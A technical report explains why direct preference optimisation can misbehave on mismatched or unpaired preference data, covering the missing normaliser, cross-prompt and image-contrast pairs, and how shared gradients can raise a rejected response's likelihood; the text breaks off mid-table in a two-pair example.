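# Unpaired preference data in direct preference optimisation: why the pairwise loss can fail and the likelihood of rejected responses can rise

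## Preference pairs, the logistic loss, and the ways a pair can be mismatched

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training is meant to make the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, much like that of an ordinary classifier. Developers still use DPO. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF,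 lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a close variant.

Direct preference optimisation assumes that both responses in an example answer the same prompt. Real data can break this assumption. A column can be shifted by one row, or a developer may have separate sets of good and bad answers with nothing to connect them. Whether such data can explain why a rejected response becomes more likely during training depends on what the loss compares.

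### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Canberra" chosen and "Sydney" rejected. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, one model writes both responses to the same prompt, and a human picks the better one.

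To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

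Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 2 higher wins about 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons between responses to one prompt carry no information about how good either is in absolute terms.

Rafailov and colleagues then asked which language model would best satisfy the RLHF objective, which trades reward against drift from a reference model (a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken before preference training). The answer ties the reward to probabilities:

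$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the optimal model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the optimal model's probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO objective as invariant to it.

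With the normaliser gone, the Bradley-Terry probability contains only quantities that a computer can read off the two models. Put $\pi_\theta$, the model in training with parameters $\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum. What is then left of a response's reward is its *implicit reward*, written $\hat r(x, y)$: the constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Asking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable gives the DPO loss:

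$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. An implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the *margin*, $m$. A single pair therefore contributes $-\log \sigma(m)$ to the loss.

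The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, has a similar shape. For one pair, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the likelihood of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, the *pair weight*, is large for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

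| Margin | Modelled chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Pair weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

Training normally begins at the middle row, where the trained model and the reference model are identical. Every implicit reward is then zero, and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. (Training starts elsewhere if the developer supplies a different model as the reference.) *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that the gradient at initialisation is $\beta/2$ times the difference between the two responses' gradients. These results hold for any two pieces of text under any two prompts, so a mismatched pair also starts at 0.693 with a weight of one half, and the first loss in the log is no evidence that the pairing is sound.

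Because $\beta$ is usually small, a small margin can reflect a large change in probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.40 to 0.30. The implicit rewards are about 0.018 and −0.029, so the margin is 0.047, and the loss has dropped only from 0.693 to 0.670. A margin of 2 at the same $\beta$ requires the ratio between the two probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. That is implausibly large for one-word answers, but over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the ratio needs to grow by only about 10% per token.

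### What practitioners expect to see

Training software records these quantities. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in its TRL library, lists the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between them, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and the raw log-probabilities. For a fixed response, the implicit reward and the log-probability rise and fall together because the reference model never changes. Across batches, the implicit reward is less noisy because a batch of long responses has low log-probabilities regardless of what the model has learnt.

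In the textbook picture, the chosen reward rises, the rejected reward falls and the margin between them widens. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes the purpose of the method in these terms, with both changes measured against the frozen reference. walkinglabs' *Training Metrics*, a page from an open course, prints an illustrative log in which the loss falls from 0.682 at step 5 to 0.210 at step 45, when the chosen reward is 0.92, the rejected reward is −0.64 and the margin is 1.56. The same page lists a rising rejected reward as a red flag. But an older guide, NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO*, describes the absolute values as not necessarily critical, as long as the chosen average stays above the rejected one, and the further above the better. Beginners understandably get confused. In the Hugging Face discussion *Understand reward metrics*, a newcomer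 whose curves had moved differently from the published ones asked which trend was correct.

The older NVIDIA guide is closer to the mathematics. The loss depends on the margin and on nothing else, as Lambert also stresses. Consider three pairs with these implicit rewards:

- chosen +1, rejected −1
- chosen −3, rejected −5
- chosen +5, rejected +3

All three have a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, so the loss does not distinguish between them. The second is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely although the margin grows. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* both discuss this as a known weakness of DPO on ordinary data. Hugging Face also notes that in practice the margin usually widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, while the chosen response contributes little.

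The third pair matters more here. Its rejected response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, but the loss has still fallen because the chosen response's likelihood has risen by a larger factor. So a rising rejected curve, though unusual, does not by itself contradict the loss or point to bad data, and one has to look at the margin as well.

### Two prompts, four responses

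A second prompt is enough to build every kind of mismatch.

- Prompt A, "What is the capital of Australia?": chosen "Canberra", rejected "Sydney".
- Prompt B, "How many legs does a spider have?": chosen "Eight", rejected "Six".

The table shows the margin that enters the loss in each case, that is, the quantity that training tries to increase.

| Kind of pair | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | $\hat r(A, \text{Canberra}) - \hat r(A, \text{Sydney})$ |
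| Cross-prompt | $\hat r(A, \text{Canberra}) - \hat r(B, \text{Six})$ |
| Mis-joined on the rejected side | $\hat r(A, \text{Canberra}) - \hat r(A, \text{Six})$ |
| Mis-joined on the chosen side | $\hat r(A, \text{Eight}) - \hat r(A, \text{Sydney})$ |
| Reversed | $\hat r(A, \text{Sydney}) - \hat r(A, \text{Canberra})$ |
| Partly shared context | $\hat r(A \text{ after } c_1, \text{Canberra}) - \hat r(A \text{ after } c_2, \text{Sydney})$ |
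| Joined at random | $\hat r(A, \text{Canberra})$ minus the implicit reward of a rejected response drawn by lot |

In a **cross-prompt pair**, the chosen and rejected responses answer different prompts, and each stays with its own prompt. "Canberra" is a good answer to A and "Six" is a bad answer to B, so each label is correct on its own. But no judge compared the two responses, and the normalisers of A and B may differ. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs deliberately. It arranges a batch as a matrix, with the chosen responses along one side and the rejected ones along the other. Ordinary DPO uses only the diagonal, where the prompts match. Relative Preference Optimization also uses the off-diagonal cells, and its main version gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar in meaning.

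The file format partly determines whether such a pair can arise by accident. NVIDIA's format stores one context, including any earlier turns of the conversation, followed by two completions, so it cannot hold a second prompt. Hugging Face recommends a format with a separate prompt field but also accepts one in which the chosen and rejected entries each include their own copy of the conversation. That second format does not itself require the two copies to match.

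In a **mis-joined pair**, one response sits under a prompt it was not written for. Both responses are scored under the same prompt, so the normaliser cancels and the comparison is formally valid. If the misplaced response is the rejected one, the label is also correct, since "Canberra" is a better answer to A than "Six". But the model learns nothing about spiders from this pair, because the loss never penalises "Six" as an answer to B.

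The margin measures change since the reference model, so this pair also starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, even though any competent model already gives "Six" a very low probability as a capital city. Training therefore pushes down a response that the model was never going to give. A stray response on the chosen side is worse, because the loss then rewards the model for answering "Eight" when asked for a capital.

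**Reversed pairs.** Swapping the labels changes only the sign of the margin. If every training pair is reversed, the training log can look normal, because "Canberra" is now the rejected response and its curve falls as it should. walkinglabs notes that the loss can still decrease normally when labels are wrong. The problem shows up only on separate validation pairs with correct labels, where "Sydney" rises relative to "Canberra" and the margin becomes negative. If only a minority of the pairs are reversed, they push the model in the opposite direction from the rest. Hugging Face offers a "robust" version of the loss for this case, in which the developer supplies an estimate of the fraction of flipped labels.

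**Pairs with partly shared context.** A prompt usually includes more than the last question, such as a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), earlier turns of a conversation, or images. Two examples can therefore share the same last question but have different contexts, shown as $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the table. If each response keeps its own context, the pair is a cross-prompt pair, though someone skimming the data may not notice. If the software keeps only one context, the pair becomes a mis-joined pair.

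When prompts include images, whether a mismatched pair is valid can depend on which image the answers are paired with. Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does this animal have?", the chosen answer is "Eight", written about a photograph of a spider, and the rejected answer is "Six", written about a photograph of a bird. If both answers are paired with the spider, the preference is correct, though partly by luck, but if they are paired with the bird, both are wrong, even though the text is the same.

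Unpaired data consist of a set of chosen responses and a set of rejected ones with no matching between them. The loss needs pairs, and one way to make them is to shuffle the rejected set and join it to the chosen set row by row. If each of $n$ prompts has one chosen and one rejected response, this produces one correct pair on average, whatever the value of $n$. With two prompts, the pairs are correct half the time, but with 10,000 prompts, only one pair in 10,000 is correct on average. The other pairs are cross-prompt pairs if each response keeps its own prompt, and mis-joined pairs if the script assigns one prompt to both responses. If the chosen and rejected responses come from entirely different prompts, no shuffle can produce a correct pair.

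### A rejected likelihood that rises while the margin shrinks

None of these mismatches changes the form of the loss. Whatever the two responses are, the loss falls as the margin between them grows, and each update adds the log-likelihood gradient of the response labelled "chosen" and subtracts that of the one labelled "rejected". It therefore looks very odd when the rejected response's likelihood rises while the chosen response's likelihood rises by less, or falls.

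If a training step computed from a single pair lowers that pair's margin from 0 to −0.5, the loss on the pair rises from 0.693 to 0.974. Likelihood displacement doesn't explain this rise, because the margin grows during displacement.

The average loss over many pairs can fall even when the average margin shrinks. Suppose one pair's margin drops from 10 to 5 while another's rises from −1 to 1. The average margin falls from 4.5 to 3, but the average loss also falls, from 0.66 to 0.16, because the first pair's loss stays close to zero. A run that starts from the reference model begins with every margin at zero and an average loss of ln 2. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin (its graph bends upwards everywhere), an average margin below zero forces the average loss above ln 2. So if the rejected responses in the training pairs gain more log-likelihood on average than the chosen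 ones, the run has ended up with a higher loss than it had before the first step.

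## Why responses to different prompts are not comparable under the loss

When the two responses in a pair answer different prompts, the normaliser doesn't cancel, but the loss still leaves it out. Whether this omission spoils training depends on what the labels "chosen" and "rejected" mean.

### Where the normaliser comes from

For a single prompt $x$ and a candidate model $\pi$, the RLHF objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from is

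$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Substituting this definition and taking $-\beta$ outside turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\big)\Big].$$

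The product inside the second logarithm is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. It would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Its actual sum is the normaliser,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

and dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is

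$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging then recovers the reward identity:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The derivation also shows that $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the objective that any model can reach on prompt $x$. It lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the reward of the best one, so it is high when the reference model already answers the prompt well. The implicit reward of the optimal model is therefore the reward of a response minus a baseline for its prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$.

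The baseline cancels between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't have to be computed by summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same invariance for reward models trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons. A million comparisons among answers about Australia and another million among answers about spiders would therefore not show which set of answers is better.

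DPO can represent only one reward function from each equivalent family. The trained model's probabilities sum to one on every prompt, which forces

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x, y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1,$$

whatever the parameters are. The implicit reward therefore always has a baseline of zero, for easy and hard prompts alike.

### A pair that spans two prompts

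Write $x_w$ for the prompt of the chosen response and $x_l$ for the prompt of the rejected one. For the optimal model, the true difference in reward is

$$r(x_w, y_w) - r(x_l, y_l) = \hat r(x_w, y_w) - \hat r(x_l, y_l) + \beta \log Z(x_w) - \beta \log Z(x_l).$$

The DPO loss contains the two implicit rewards and omits the two normalisers.

A small example shows how large the omitted term can be. Suppose two prompts, A and B, each have only two possible answers, which are equally likely under the reference model, and let $\beta = 1$. The answers to A have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and those to B have rewards of 0.2 and 0.0. The normaliser for A is $(e^{1.0} + e^{0.8})/2 \approx 2.47$, and its logarithm is about 0.905. For B, the logarithm of the normaliser is about 0.105.

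| Answer | Reward | $\beta \log Z$ | Optimal implicit reward | Optimal probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, better | 1.0 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| A, worse | 0.8 | 0.905 | −0.105 | 0.45 |
| B, better | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| B, worse | 0.0 | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0.45 |

The answers to the two prompts have identical implicit rewards, although even the worse answer to A is much better than either answer to B. If the better answer to B is paired, as chosen, with the worse answer to A, as rejected, the implicit margin is 0.095 − (−0.105) = 0.2. The true difference in reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is lower by 0.8 because the two prompts have different normalisers.

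The two responses in a mis-joined pair are still comparable under the loss, because both are scored under the same prompt and so share one normaliser. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made such pairs in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* by moving rejected answers to other prompts and scoring them under those prompts.

### What the labels mean

Suppose first that a judge compares quality across prompts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this judge prefers the better answer to B over the worse answer to A 35% of the time, whereas the optimal model's implicit rewards imply 55%. Training on the judge's labels therefore moves the model away from the optimum, even if the judge makes no systematic errors. To match the labels, the model would have to make the worse answer to A 1.82 times as probable as the better answer to B, instead of the optimal 0.82 times.

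If each prompt had only two possible answers, the model couldn't fit both these labels and the ordinary same-prompt labels. Real prompts have a vast number of possible answers, so the model can also move probability to or from the unlabelled ones. Suppose the two labelled answers to each prompt start at 10% each, and unlabelled answers share the other 80%. The model can then fit every comparison, within and across prompts, by raising the probability of both labelled answers to prompt A and lowering that of both labelled answers to prompt B. If it splits the missing 0.8 evenly between the prompts, the worse answer to A rises from 10% to 13.4%, although it is the rejected answer in its own pair, and the better answer to B falls from 10% to 7.4%, although it is the chosen one.

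So correct labels can raise the likelihood of a rejected response if they compare quality across prompts. The loss doesn't determine whether the average implicit reward of the two worse answers is positive or negative, though. It is negative if the model splits the 0.8 evenly, but positive if the model puts the whole 0.8 into raising the answers to A. In both cases the margin between the two answers to each prompt stays at 0.2, so this mechanism cannot explain why a same-prompt margin would shrink.

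More often, "chosen" means that a response is good for its own prompt, as with "Canberra" and "Six". We would then want to remove the baseline. The example compares the better of the two answers to B with the worse of the two answers to A, so a positive margin is right and the true reward difference of −0.6 is irrelevant.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found the same centring in ordinary DPO. They averaged the loss over all responses the data-generating model might produce, and rewrote it as a term that treats each response separately plus a regulariser that doesn't depend on the labels. In the first term, a response's score is its average chance of beating a response to the same prompt, minus one half. These scores average zero on each prompt. For both A and B above, they are 0.025 for the better answer and −0.025 for the worse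 one. Even correctly paired data therefore give DPO only an answer's quality relative to other answers to its prompt, and in that sense a cross-prompt pair with own-prompt labels loses no information.

It can still give the wrong strength. Suppose judges compare the two answers to each prompt many times and pick the better one 55% of the time. Someone then separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones and joins each chosen answer to a rejected answer from the other prompt. The better answer to A can now meet the worse answer to B in two ways:

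- A's answer is chosen and B's is rejected, with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30.
- A's answer is rejected and B's is chosen, with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20.

The logarithm of the ratio between these is 0.4, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.4, twice the correct value. The trained model gives the better answer to each prompt a probability of 60% rather than 55%. Shuffling keeps the direction of the preference but doubles its strength, much as halving $\beta$ would. The strength doubles because the loss treats the two independent judgements in each joined pair as one.

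Researchers have also tried to deal with the baseline directly. Yin and colleagues write out both normalisers for their cross-prompt pairs, then drop them, arguing that prompts with similar meanings should have similar normalisers and that their main weighting favours such prompts. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) uses single scored responses, so there is no second response to cancel the baseline, and its method instead learns the baseline as a function of the prompt.

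### Conversations that diverge

The normaliser depends on everything the model reads before it answers, so two responses can have different normalisers even if the original instruction was the same. For example, a language agent shopping on a website reads the instruction, acts, sees the result, and acts again. Two attempts at the same task start in the same state, but a single different click gives them different histories.

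Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, pointed out that in multi-turn tasks the normaliser $Z(s)$ depends on the current state $s$ and no longer cancels between the preferred attempt and the other one. To avoid this, they penalise drift in the agent's *occupancy measure* rather than in its choice of action at each state. The occupancy measure is the distribution of state-action pairs that the agent visits over the whole task, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per turn. Because this is one distribution over all state-action pairs, normalising it gives a constant $Z$ that is the same in every state.

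Even a constant $\beta \log Z$ doesn't cancel if one attempt is longer than the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it has a total weight of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in a two-turn attempt and about 3.44 in a four-turn attempt. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's total by the sum of its discount weights, so that $\beta \log Z$ has a weight of one on each side and cancels. The resulting loss gives more weight to early turns and becomes ordinary single-turn DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero. They acknowledge that the loss is, in general, an approximation. An agent's next state contains its previous state and action, so the ideal occupancy measure may be one that no agent can produce.

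Their account of the original problem is arguably too pessimistic. It applies the single-turn solution at every state, whereas the optimal agent on a long task also takes into account where an action leads. Let $V(s)$ be the best value of the penalised objective from state $s$ onwards. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal agent satisfies

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

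at every turn. Summing over an attempt cancels the values of all the intermediate states and leaves only $V(s_0)$, which both attempts share. So different histories don't break the comparison by themselves. Chance does, because if the same action can lead to different states, a lucky or unlucky outcome leaves a remainder that the agent's probabilities don't capture. The argument also needs both attempts to start from the same state, so it doesn't help someone who pairs attempts at two different tasks.

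### The same answer under two images

Models that read images as well as text provide a clearer example, because researchers created the mismatch deliberately. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small image-text model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run without the images. The two models scored about the same on a benchmark for hallucination (claims that the image doesn't support). DPO had apparently taught the model which text looked better but little about the images.

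To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a loss that keeps the response fixed and changes the image. The chosen side is the good response under the original image $m_w$, and the rejected side is the same response under a cropped image $m_l$. With $q$ for the question, the margin is

$$\hat r(m_w, q, y_w) - \hat r(m_l, q, y_w).$$

This is a cross-prompt pair in which the two prompts differ only in the image. The normalisers for the two images needn't be equal, but the loss has no term for them. The full method still produced lower hallucination rates on the benchmark than plain DPO, with 42% against 56% for Bunny and 54% against 65% for the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Some of the gain may come from another addition, an anchor that pushes the implicit reward of the chosen response above zero to counter likelihood displacement.

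Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that this loss doesn't follow from DPO's derivation because it omits the constant $c = \beta \log Z(m_w, q) - \beta \log Z(m_l, q)$. They compare the gradients with and without this constant. If $m$ is the implicit margin, the pair weight should be $\sigma(-(m + c))$, but the existing loss uses $\sigma(-m)$. The rest of the gradient is identical. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, a pair with $c = -0.8$ should have a weight of 0.69 but has 0.50. In their view, treating $c$ as zero for every pair makes the model attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones.

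But the same calculation suggests why the image loss can work. Leaving out $c$ changes the size of the update from any one labelled pair, but not its direction. It did more damage in the two-prompt example because the judge did not always prefer the same response, and training settles where the updates from opposite labels balance. If the judge prefers the chosen response with probability $p$, the updates balance where $\sigma(m + c) = p$ with the constant and where $\sigma(m) = p$ without it. In the image pairs, the original is always preferred to the crop, so there are no opposite labels and no balance point to shift. Leaving out $c$ then only changes how much each pair counts.

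Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids the normalising constant. They find a similar image with its own good response, then compare the two responses under each image in turn. If one photograph shows a spider and the other a bird, and the question is how many legs the animal has, the model should prefer "Eight" to "Two" for the spider and "Two" to "Eight" for the bird. Each comparison uses only one image, so the constant cancels. In this report's terms, both are deliberately mis-joined pairs in which the stray response is correctly labelled as rejected.

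Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same data and settings:

| Method | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Hallucination rate, Object-HalBench | Accuracy, AMBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% |
| Image contrast (Wang and colleagues) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 80.6% |
| Symmetric comparison (Liu and colleagues) | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |

The symmetric version beats the image contrast on all three measures, but only narrowly on Object-HalBench, where plain DPO does much better than both. Liu and colleagues suspect that their training data, built from automatic captions, are weak on fine visual detail. The table doesn't show how much the normaliser matters, because the symmetric method also uses different pairs and adds a term that keeps the two margins similar in size. Isolating the normaliser's effect would require a run that uses Wang and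 colleagues' pairs and adds an estimate of $c$.

### Why a separate reward model can use cross-prompt comparisons

This obstacle is specific to methods that express rewards through a model's probabilities. In standard RLHF, a separate reward model scores each response to a prompt, and the scores for a prompt need not satisfy any fixed sum. It can give the answers to A scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and those to B scores of 0.2 and 0.0, which reproduces the judge's cross-prompt preferences exactly. The difference in baseline between A and B does no harm when developers then train the language model against these scores, because adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the optimal model.

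Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that cross-prompt comparisons can be better than within-prompt ones. Two answers sampled from one model for the same prompt are often about equally good, so the judge's label is close to random. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, which makes them easier to judge. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about how rewards are distributed, the expected accuracy of the labels is at least as high across prompts as within them. In the example with A and B, the judge is right 55% of the time within a prompt and about 69% of the time across the four cross-prompt pairs.

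More accurate labels don't necessarily make a reward model better at choosing among answers to the same prompt. Many of the easy cross-prompt labels only record that one prompt's answers are better than another's. These labels help the model choose within a prompt if it learns general signs of quality from them, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Sun and colleagues tested this with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, used them to pick the best of many sampled answers to each test prompt, and measured the quality of those answers. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each training prompt were of similar quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best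 of ten answers with the worst. Randomly sampled pairs, which are the realistic case, had reward gaps close to those of the similar pairs.

The judge in these experiments was a reward model with simulated noise, which limits how far the result generalises. A reward model scores responses to all prompts on a single scale by construction. A human comparing a poem about autumn with an answer about tax law may have no such scale, so human labels could be noisier when the two responses answer different prompts than when they answer the same one.

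The finding doesn't carry over to DPO, which can represent the difference between prompts only through the probabilities of the answers. Someone with cross-prompt quality labels can still use them indirectly, by training a reward model that then ranks several answers to each prompt. The two answers in each resulting pair share a prompt, so DPO can train on them without the missing term.

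## How a training step can raise the likelihood of a rejected response

The likelihood of a rejected response can rise because all responses share one set of parameters. A training step that raises one response's likelihood also shifts the likelihood of every other response, including answers to other prompts. These shifts can outweigh the loss's downward push on the rejected response. Shared parameters are a more direct cause than the missing normaliser, which doesn't explain why the margin between two answers to the same prompt would shrink.

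### A single pair

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. Each gradient is a list with one number per parameter, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that parameter increases. If a small step changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the log-likelihood of a response with gradient $g$ changes by about $g \cdot \Delta\theta$, the dot product of the two lists.

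On one pair, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$. The factor in front is positive and is the same for both responses, so it can be dropped. The changes are then

$$\Delta_w = |g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2, \qquad \Delta_w - \Delta_l = |g_w - g_l|^2.$$

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive these formulas in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They use the term *gradient entanglement* because the change in each response's likelihood depends on the gradient of the other. If the dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ were zero, the likelihood of the chosen response would always rise and that of the rejected response would always fall. A large positive dot product can reverse either change, so three outcomes are possible.

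| Condition | Example | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $g_w \cdot g_l$ below both squared lengths | $g_w = (2,0)$, $g_l = (0,1)$ | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| $g_w \cdot g_l$ between $\lvert g_w\rvert^2$ and a larger $\lvert g_l\rvert^2$ | $g_w = (1,0)$, $g_l = (2,0)$ | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| $g_w \cdot g_l$ between $\lvert g_l\rvert^2$ and a larger $\lvert g_w\rvert^2$ | $g_w = (2,0)$, $g_l = (1,0)$ | +2 | +1 | +1 |

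The middle row shows likelihood displacement. In the last row, the rejected response becomes more likely even though the pair is correct and the step reduces the loss. This requires the chosen response's gradient to be longer than the rejected response's and to point in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would make it more common for both likelihoods to fall than for both to rise, but they recorded both kinds of run.

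A fourth outcome, in which the rejected response gains on the chosen one and the margin shrinks, can't happen when a model is trained on a single pair with small, plain gradient steps. Each step changes the margin by a squared length, which can't be negative, however badly the two responses are matched.

### When the two gradients overlap

Whether a pair is entangled depends largely on how much text its two responses share. Yuan and colleagues first consider one-token answers in a model where only the last layer learns and the probability starts evenly spread over $M$ tokens. The dot product is then $-|h|^2/M$, where $h$ is the model's internal state just before the answer. Substituting this into the formulas gives a rise of $|h|^2$ for the chosen token and an equal fall for the rejected one, which is the textbook result.

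Longer answers behave differently. For example, the chosen response might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response the same sentence with "negative". The contrasting words have opposed gradients, but the words after them are the same and appear in nearly the same context. The loss pushes the probability of those shared words up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, using almost the same parameters. Under an assumption about which context makes the shared ending more probable, Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen response gains likelihood at the contrasting word and loses it at every later word. If the ending is long enough, the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely.

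Yuan and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 small, using sentiment labels placed in phrases of different lengths. The similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients was negative for one-word answers and positive for answers with a shared ending. The longer the ending, the greater the similarity and the more likelihood the chosen response lost. But the measured dot products did not cross the threshold in the formula, even in runs where the chosen likelihood fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The theory predicts the trend better than the exact point at which a response's likelihood changes direction.

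Answers to unrelated prompts usually share fewer words in similar contexts, so their gradients should overlap less. If so, training on a cross-prompt pair alone should raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one more often than training on a correct pair does. This is an inference, because the experiments used only correct pairs.

### Several pairs in one step

In practice a step combines many pairs, and each pair also feels the updates from the others. The extension to a batch is derived here. Let $d_i = g_w - g_l$ for pair $i$, and let $w_i$ be its pair weight. Without the learning rate and $\beta$, the step is $\sum_i w_i d_i$, and the margin of pair $j$ changes by

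$$\Delta m_j = d_j \cdot \sum_i w_i d_i.$$

The pair's own contribution, $w_j |d_j|^2$, is never negative, but the contributions from other pairs can be. Take two pairs at the start of training, when both weights are one half. The step is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1,0) + (-3,1)\big] = (-1,\ 0.5),$$

and the four responses move as follows.

| Response | Gradient | Change in log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
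| Pair 1, chosen | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| Pair 1, rejected | (−2, 0) | +2 |
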